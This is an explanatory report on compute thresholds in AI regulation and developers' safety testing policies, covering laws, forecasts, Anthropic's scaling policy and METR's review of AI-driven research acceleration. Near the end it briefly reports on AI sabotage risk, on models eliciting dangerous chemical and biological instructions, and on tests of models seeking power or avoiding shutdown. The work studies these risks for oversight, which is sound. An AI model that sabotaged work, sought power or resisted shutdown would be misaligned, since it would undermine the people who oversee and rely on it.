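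Proposals for international treaties go further, using compute to set a limit above which nobody may train a model. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the Californian threshold.

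### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute is one of the few possible signs of a dangerous model that a developer knows before the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that outsiders can check it, because a cloud provider can see how many operations a customer has paid for without learning how the model works. They also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute to stay under it will generally end up with a weaker model.

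Compute also tracks cost, so compute thresholds leave small companies and universities outside the rules. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,000 chip-years on the Nvidia A100 chips from the first section's example, or about $130 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour. The real bill would be higher, because chips in a large cluster spend some of their time waiting for data. A run at the EU's threshold would cost a tenth as much.

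Heim and Koessler want the threshold used as a first filter. A company that crosses it should have to study the risks, and capability tests should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could also require some safeguards from the start, provided the company may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. They found that the EU's rules and the executive order mostly fitted this design.

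The best-known case against compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that a fixed threshold may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that some of these problems are real but object that the paper neglects the thresholds' purpose and misdescribes some existing rules.

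Much of this disagreement is about which mistakes matter. Calling the threshold a first filter is a much better answer to the objection that it catches harmless models than to the objection that it misses dangerous ones. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer carries out some unnecessary tests and paperwork, which Heim and Koessler can reasonably call tolerable. But if a dangerous model stays below it, the capability tests that were supposed to correct for a crude proxy never begin.

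A ban under the treaty proposals has no second stage, so compute alone determines whether a model may exist. Heim and Koessler consider compute too crude for that use. Supporters of a ban can reply that they accept losing many harmless models to stop one catastrophic one. That position is coherent, but it makes the exact threshold far more important, and the proposed thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand.

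### How many models cross the threshold

A compute threshold is useful as a filter only if most models fall below it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. They project the industry's total training compute for each year, divide it among models of different sizes according to the historical pattern, and count the models above each threshold. They expect the number of new models above a fixed threshold to grow every year.

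Epoch AI made a similar projection a month later, in May 2025. The projection starts with the largest training run of each year, which depends on investment, how much computing a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was from 2010 to 2024, and randomly samples models from that distribution. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable new models grows by 18% a year.

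| Scenario | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once the computing clusters already under construction are finished. The aggressive scenario includes a single cluster costing about $1 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI lowered its investment assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios because the original ones implied unreasonable electricity demand.

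The two forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's median count grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 118 at the end of 2028, inside Kumar and Manning's range. But both extend the historical distribution of compute across models, so they could easily be wrong together. Epoch AI's scenarios also differ widely even 19 months ahead, with the aggressive count for the start of 2027 eight times the conservative one.

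A regulator's count could differ from either forecast because the regulator may define a single model differently. Epoch AI counts each new pretraining run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, count as one. A law that treats every released version as a separate model would count more. Epoch AI also counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used, which makes little difference near the frontier but a lot below it. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, but only 156 of them were notable.

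Heim and Koessler point out that as chips improve, a fixed number of operations gets cheaper, so the rules burden smaller and smaller developers. California's revenue test partly addresses this by requiring only basic transparency from small companies that cross 10²⁶ operations. The EU's presumption has no comparable revenue exemption, so the Commission would have to deal with most of the 103 to 306 models individually or raise the threshold.

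### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

The threshold does not reliably capture the most capable models, which makes it a bigger problem that it captures too many. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ FLOP, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

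backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes a further detail from the disclosure, that many of the models used "considerably less". The post also reports a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Anthropic's models therefore fell below 10²⁶ even on a broad definition of training compute.

One outside estimate shows how such errors arise. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Claude Opus 4-series models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov worked backwards from the cost of running the models, which depends on their size and on how efficiently the chips are used. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov lowered the assumed efficiency, model size and amount of text per parameter, and halved the estimated number of chips. Each original assumption was plausible,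 but together they wrongly put the models above the legal threshold.

Nesov had also assumed that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit number format and now thinks it was 16-bit. The difference matters legally because the American rules count operations regardless of their precision. Nesov notes that older chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, and Nvidia's Rubin chips 4.4 times as many. A Rubin cluster that performs 5 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations could perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in the same time and at about the same cost. The choice of format would then decide whether California's law applied, since the 16-bit run would be below its threshold and the 8-bit run well above it. The 8-bit model would probably also be better, because it could learn from more text.

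Errors of this size are fairly harmless to forecasts of model counts. If everyone's compute were a third of what forecasters thought, and the largest run still grew 4.6-fold a year, each forecast count would be reached about nine months late. Such errors matter more to a regulator who needs to know whether one particular model is over the threshold. The regulator can ask the developer, but any outside check based on public information could be off by a factor of three.

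The disclosure affects California and New York most directly, because their laws both set the compute threshold at 10²⁶. Anthropic probably remains subject to California's SB 53. Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's models, and Nesov guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. One run that large is therefore enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above the law's $500 million cutoff.

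The duties, however, apply to frontier models. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is not legally a frontier model, even if it was the most capable model in the world when it was released. A company whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP would have no duties under the act, whatever its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

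Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that later policy can be based on it. If the law exempts some of the most capable models, that evidence will have gaps where legislators most need it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws on the ground that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The duties are flexible, but a fixed numerical threshold determines who must meet them.

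The legislature foresaw a version of the problem. According to one of the act's findings, models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, a database entry with the text of the law). The finding does not mention frontier models that fall below the threshold.

The EU is better placed. Its threshold is ten times lower, so it still covers a model trained with somewhat less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though "considerably less" does not establish how many Claude models come near 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, but this works only if it learns about the model in time, which the notification duty was meant to ensure.

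The same disclosure has worse consequences for a treaty. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which countries would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, so they could safely publish new training methods. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, someone could use the published methods to train a dangerous model on a smaller, unmonitored cluster. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan allows for and that the pause could not last as long.

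Nesov is less pessimistic. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods that arrived in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. On those guesses, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about right for the strongest public models today, but any further reduction would put models of that quality below it.

Compute still matters. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Compute and capability can remain correlated among models from the same year even as a fixed compute figure stops indicating a particular level of capability. A threshold needs more than a correlation, because it has to separate the models that need scrutiny from the rest at one particular value.

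### Reinforcement learning and the legal count

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining compute. They argued that scaling laws describe performance as a function of pretraining compute, so there was no empirical basis for adding other compute. The other compute was also small, usually around 1% of pretraining compute and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They also argued that downstream developers modify the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would be impractical.

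The EU and California both count more than pre-training compute toward their thresholds. The EU's Recital 111 includes activities meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

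Reinforcement learning has strengthened the case for the broader count, because the compute it uses grows with the length of the tasks. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the developer then trains it on a million problems, with 64 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes about six more, for a total of 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 8.5% of pretraining, within the range that Heim and Koessler had in mind. If the problems are long programming tasks and each attempt takes 200,000 tokens, reinforcement learning uses 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as pretraining.

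A legal total that counts these operations still treats one in pretraining and one in reinforcement learning as if they added equally to a model's ability. The previous section's comparison of GPT-4o and o3 suggests otherwise, since o3 was far more capable at almost the same pretraining loss. If much of a model's ability comes from a stage that adds, say, a tenth to its compute, the total will barely reflect the improvement. Heim and Koessler's objection that nobody has a scaling law for the sum therefore still stands, but it is now also an argument against relying on pretraining compute.

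The EU's rule for modified models has the same weakness. A company that takes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not become a provider, because the added compute is well under one-third of the original. Yet by the estimates cited earlier, such training can improve a model as much as a several-fold increase in compute would.

Distillation produces an even larger gap. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model then generates a trillion tokens of training text, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second model with 100 billion parameters trains on this text and nine trillion other tokens, which takes another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the text, the second model's total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the EU's threshold, although the second model has gained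 some of the abilities of the first, which is far above it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had a separate clause for distilled frontier models that cost more than $5 million to make.

### Compute spent after training

Legal thresholds count the compute used to train a model, but not the compute it uses afterwards to answer questions. A reasoning model can use as much of the latter as its operator will pay for, by writing longer chains of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing the best. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and a million tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10¹⁷. This thousandfold increase changes what the model can do but not its legal status. Fifty million of the longer answers would use 10²⁵ FLOP, which equals the EU's training threshold.

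By the estimate cited earlier, the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which gives a rough idea of the size of this gap. A reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might perform like an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, but California's threshold would cover only the second. The tenfold figure is an average over benchmarks, and the gain could be much larger for mathematics than for, say, recalling facts about viruses.

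Adding inference to the count would be difficult because nobody knows before release how much compute people will use to run a model. Much of that compute also goes to harmless requests. A law could instead regulate the machines. Heim and Koessler mention that Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain speed, whether their owners used them to train models or to run them. Aguirre proposes limiting the speed at which anyone may run a model to 10²⁰ operations per second, in addition to the cap on training. A regulator can learn from such rules who is able to run a model at great length, but not which model they are running or why.

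### Revising the figure

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold regularly. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure. The department can only advise, and legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition (California Assembly, 2025). A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, when the models Kaplan described will be up to two years old.

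The Commission can act faster, but it would first have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler list good reasons for both. One reason to lower it is that more efficient algorithms put dangerous abilities within reach of smaller training runs. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper chips bring in more small developers and that experience may show models just above the threshold to be safe. Changes in society's defences also affect where the threshold should be. If the threshold covered 300 models but missed several frontier models, a regulator would have reason to move it in both directions, which is impossible with a single number.

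California could lower its compute threshold more easily than the EU could, since its revenue test already exempts small companies from the heavier duties. At 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would probably cover most frontier models again, and a start-up that crossed it would have to file a short report. But the benefit would be temporary. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, that decline would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months.

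Adjusting the threshold automatically for algorithmic progress would avoid the delays, but it would replace a number that everyone can check with one that researchers dispute. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute, which accounts for algorithmic progress, a better guide to risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. The estimates in the section on algorithmic progress differ so widely that, after two years, an automatic adjustment could put the threshold anywhere within a factor of 100.

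### Thresholds that follow the largest model

Another approach is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could handle. Epoch AI's scenarios for roughly the same group in 2030 range from 3 models to 56, with a median of 11, so the workload might be less stable than Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

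A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run keeps the number of covered models steady by exempting levels of capability it once covered. Suppose the largest run used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵, and many of the Claude models below 10²⁶ would be covered. If Anthropic then trained its next model with 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10²⁶, and a new model trained with 10²⁶ would be exempt. That new model would probably be more capable than the ones covered the year before, because its developer would have better methods. If the concern is that a model can help someone make a weapon, the danger remains when a rival trains a larger one.

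The rule would also be hard to apply. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology is to favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). A fixed figure does well on all three criteria. Under a relative threshold, a company would need to know its largest competitor's training compute. This is normally secret, and Nesov, an unusually careful outsider, overestimated it by a factor of three or more. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and publish the resulting threshold each year, but this would reveal roughly how large the leading run was.

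A relative threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find out what the leading companies are doing, but it doesn't track a particular danger well.

### Testing what a model can do

Testing a model's capabilities removes the need to infer them from compute. The EU's Article 51 already uses high-impact capability as the criterion and treats compute as grounds for presuming it. Heim and Koessler think tests are more closely related to risk than compute is, but too slow and expensive for a first filter and impossible to run before a model has been trained. A developer could forecast the results, but the forecast would be subject to the errors described in the section on test scores.

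Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with numbers of users, to catch the most widely used. If a model must both cross the compute threshold and fail a test, every model that Kaplan described falls outside California's rules before anyone tests it. If either is enough, the law covers them, but someone has to run at least a cheap test on many smaller models. General benchmarks, which most developers run anyway, could serve as that test, with expensive tests of dangerous abilities reserved for models that score near the frontier.

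On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that would require independent testing throughout training, development and release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Testing partly trained models would give some warning before release, but it would not replace advance notice, because an independent tester has to know that a training run is happening.

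### Regulating the company

A law could also cover everything a developer builds if the developer exceeds a set size or level of spending. Anthropic would be subject to such a law whether training a particular Claude model took 3 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and suggested annual spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. That spending also includes the cost of experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so no one would have to decide which operations belong to which model.

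A spending threshold applied to each model covers less as chips get cheaper, just when more developers can afford to train a dangerous model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. The spending threshold for fine-tuned models was $10 million, and ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that both amounts were to rise with inflation. At the chip price assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $130 million and would have been covered. If the price fell by a third, the same run would cost less than $90 million and be exempt. Falling prices have less effect on a threshold based on a company's total spending, since companies tend to spend what they save on more computing.

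Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a revenue threshold can miss important developers, such as a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors and sells nothing. Any rule that applies to companies also misses a small group that obtains a capable open model and removes its safeguards. A compute threshold misses that group too, because modifying the model takes so little compute.

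On present evidence, company size is probably the best trigger for continuing duties, because a company's spending does not depend on how quickly algorithms improve and few companies are involved. A compute threshold is still worth keeping for advance notice of individual training runs, since it is the only one of these measures that can alert a regulator to a large run by a developer it has never heard of.

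California's new recommendations move partly in this direction. They call for baseline standards for all AI companies, authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human input. The cap would depend on what a company is doing with its models, regardless of how much compute they used. Standards for all companies would close the gap below 10²⁶, but they would also bring back the burden on small developers that the threshold was designed to avoid. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The Department of Technology's first report on the definitions is due the same month.

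## Developers' own testing rules: how much change is assumed safe between tests

AI developers also test their models under their own safety policies. A company can't repeat every test after each small change to a model, so its policy has to treat one set of results as valid for later versions, up to some amount of change. Early policies measured that change in effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as well as extra training.

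Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic had to repeat its tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, from 2024, used a sixfold increase. Anthropic's tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer of effective compute between a model that passed and a dangerous ability, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If the next tests came after a fourfold increase, that left a 1.5-fold margin in effective compute for anything the earlier tests had missed.

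### The assumptions behind the buffer

A rule like this needs a reliable measure of effective compute, but the estimates of algorithmic progress described earlier range from about 1.6-fold to 16-fold a year. If a developer kept its training compute constant, efficiency gains alone would reach a fourfold threshold about every three years at the lowest rate and every six months at the highest.

The buffer also assumes that dangerous abilities grow smoothly. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and its success rate follows the formula that Apple's researchers fitted to benchmark scores, with an exponent of 0.2. Six times the compute would then raise the rate to about 4%. A buffer works well for growth like that, but it works badly for an ability like GPT-3's arithmetic, which stayed near zero and then improved sharply, because a model's failures give little sign of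 how close the rise is.

Later training can also use up the margin. Heim and Koessler report that improvements after pretraining can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A 20-fold gain on top of the sixfold one would raise the success rate in the example to 17%. The three-month limit partly guarded against this, because it required new tests even if compute had not grown.

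Better prompting can add ability without any training. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or make several attempts and keep the best. Repeated attempts alone can matter a lot, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Anthropic still thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

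Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions and considered the risk minimal, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time. But this reasoning fails when an ability is about to rise suddenly, which is when a buffer is most needed.

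### From a multiple to a judgement

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer that month and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from a dangerous ability, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the test results. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time limit to six months, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

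Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy gives no number for "significantly" because, Anthropic says, AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

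A judgement can take account of reinforcement learning and better prompting, which a compute multiple measures badly. But outsiders can't check when Anthropic must produce a new analysis, and a fixed interval allows more change when progress speeds up. If Anthropic's best model gains 15 points a year on the AECI, the company's capability index, it gains 7.5 points in six months, but at 29 points a year it gains 14.5, almost the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

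Anthropic has sometimes explicitly made safety claims about models that did not exist yet. In 2025 it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. It said this would also hold for future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### The slope of an index as a trigger

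Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is "dramatic acceleration", which means that the company observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as they ever did over a sustained period without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress. In a footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

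This is a demanding standard. If compute still grows threefold in a year, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would have to work more than three times as fast to achieve this, because they also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, tripling the pace of efficiency gains takes a ninefold speed-up in labour.

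To check for acceleration, Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to its models' AECI scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It introduced this test with Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that assessment, lists the results for three choices of where the line bends:

| Model at the bend | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
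|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio varies so much because a bend late in the data leaves very few models to fit a line to. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one model lands 6 points above the trend. A line to it from a model on the trend rises at 51 points a year if the earlier model was released two months before, and at 27 points a year if it was released six months before. Those slopes are 3.4 and 1.8 times the normal rate. A single lucky or unusually large model could produce either ratio even if the underlying pace had not changed.

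Anthropic attributed the bend to advances by human researchers. The index was also less certain for Mythos Preview than for older models, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. The slope is a late signal because it reflects the work that went into building a model, not what the model will contribute to its successors.

### METR's assessment

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

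According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's next report, released in August, said that AI had sped up research significantly but not yet by a factor of two. In the confidential version, Anthropic was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

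METR published that review on 5 November with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and internal forecasts among the redacted material. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

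The main public evidence is the AECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

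The policy's threshold of 2 lies well inside the interval, so we can't tell from the index whether Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it has. Cotra also quotes Anthropic's filing for a share offering, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to assess, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement more credible. But it depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

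Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but it would not automatically stop development. Anthropic has promised to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

### A jump or a steeper trend

Claude Mythos belongs to a new and larger family of models, so there was good reason to expect a one-off jump in capability. Mowshowitz says the public models alone fit a pattern of a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because they continue to improve faster than the old trend.

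However, the data also fit a mixture of the two. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches METR's chart quite well. Allowing for a jump moves the estimate from just under the policy's threshold to clearly below it. If the old slope was 15 points a year, growth from now on would be 24.5 points a year with the jump and 28.5 without it. Detecting that difference would probably take at least another year of models. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones, in which case they add little independent evidence.

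A steeper slope would not be enough to identify its cause. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast, so a change in training method can produce the whole pattern without AI systems helping with the research.

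If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its pace should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should keep increasing. METR saw evidence on this question that nostalgebraist could not, but the public can only wait for more models to show which explanation is right.

### Forecasting rare failures

A model's risk can also grow between tests even if nobody changes the model, because more people use it. A developer might test a few thousand queries before release, and users then send billions, so a harmful answer that never appeared in the test could still appear in use.

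Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response, even if it usually refuses. They then take the ten most dangerous queries and fit

−log(*p*) = k × n⁻ᵈ

where *p* is the probability of a harmful response to the worst of n queries, and k and d are constants. The formula has the same shape as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores, with the number of queries in place of compute.

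Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the harmful response 0.01% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Each tenfold increase in queries then halves −log(*p*). The formula predicts 10% for the worst query in 10,000 and 32% for the worst in 100,000. A developer who ran each of 1,000 test queries once could easily see no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and this rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were much larger, which raised the average error across all settings to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the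 time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses other useful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. They predicted correctly 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. They also forecast how often a model would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but only on synthetic multiple-choice questions.

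In the paper, the researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand in the number of queries, and they think the method would extend to billions. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which is only twice as far on a logarithmic chart as they tested, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight over that range.

The forecasts also assume that later queries resemble the test queries. Attackers who learn from their failures would break that assumption, and so would ordinary users who find new uses for a model. Each curve describes a single model, so a developer who trains that model further has to collect a new sample.
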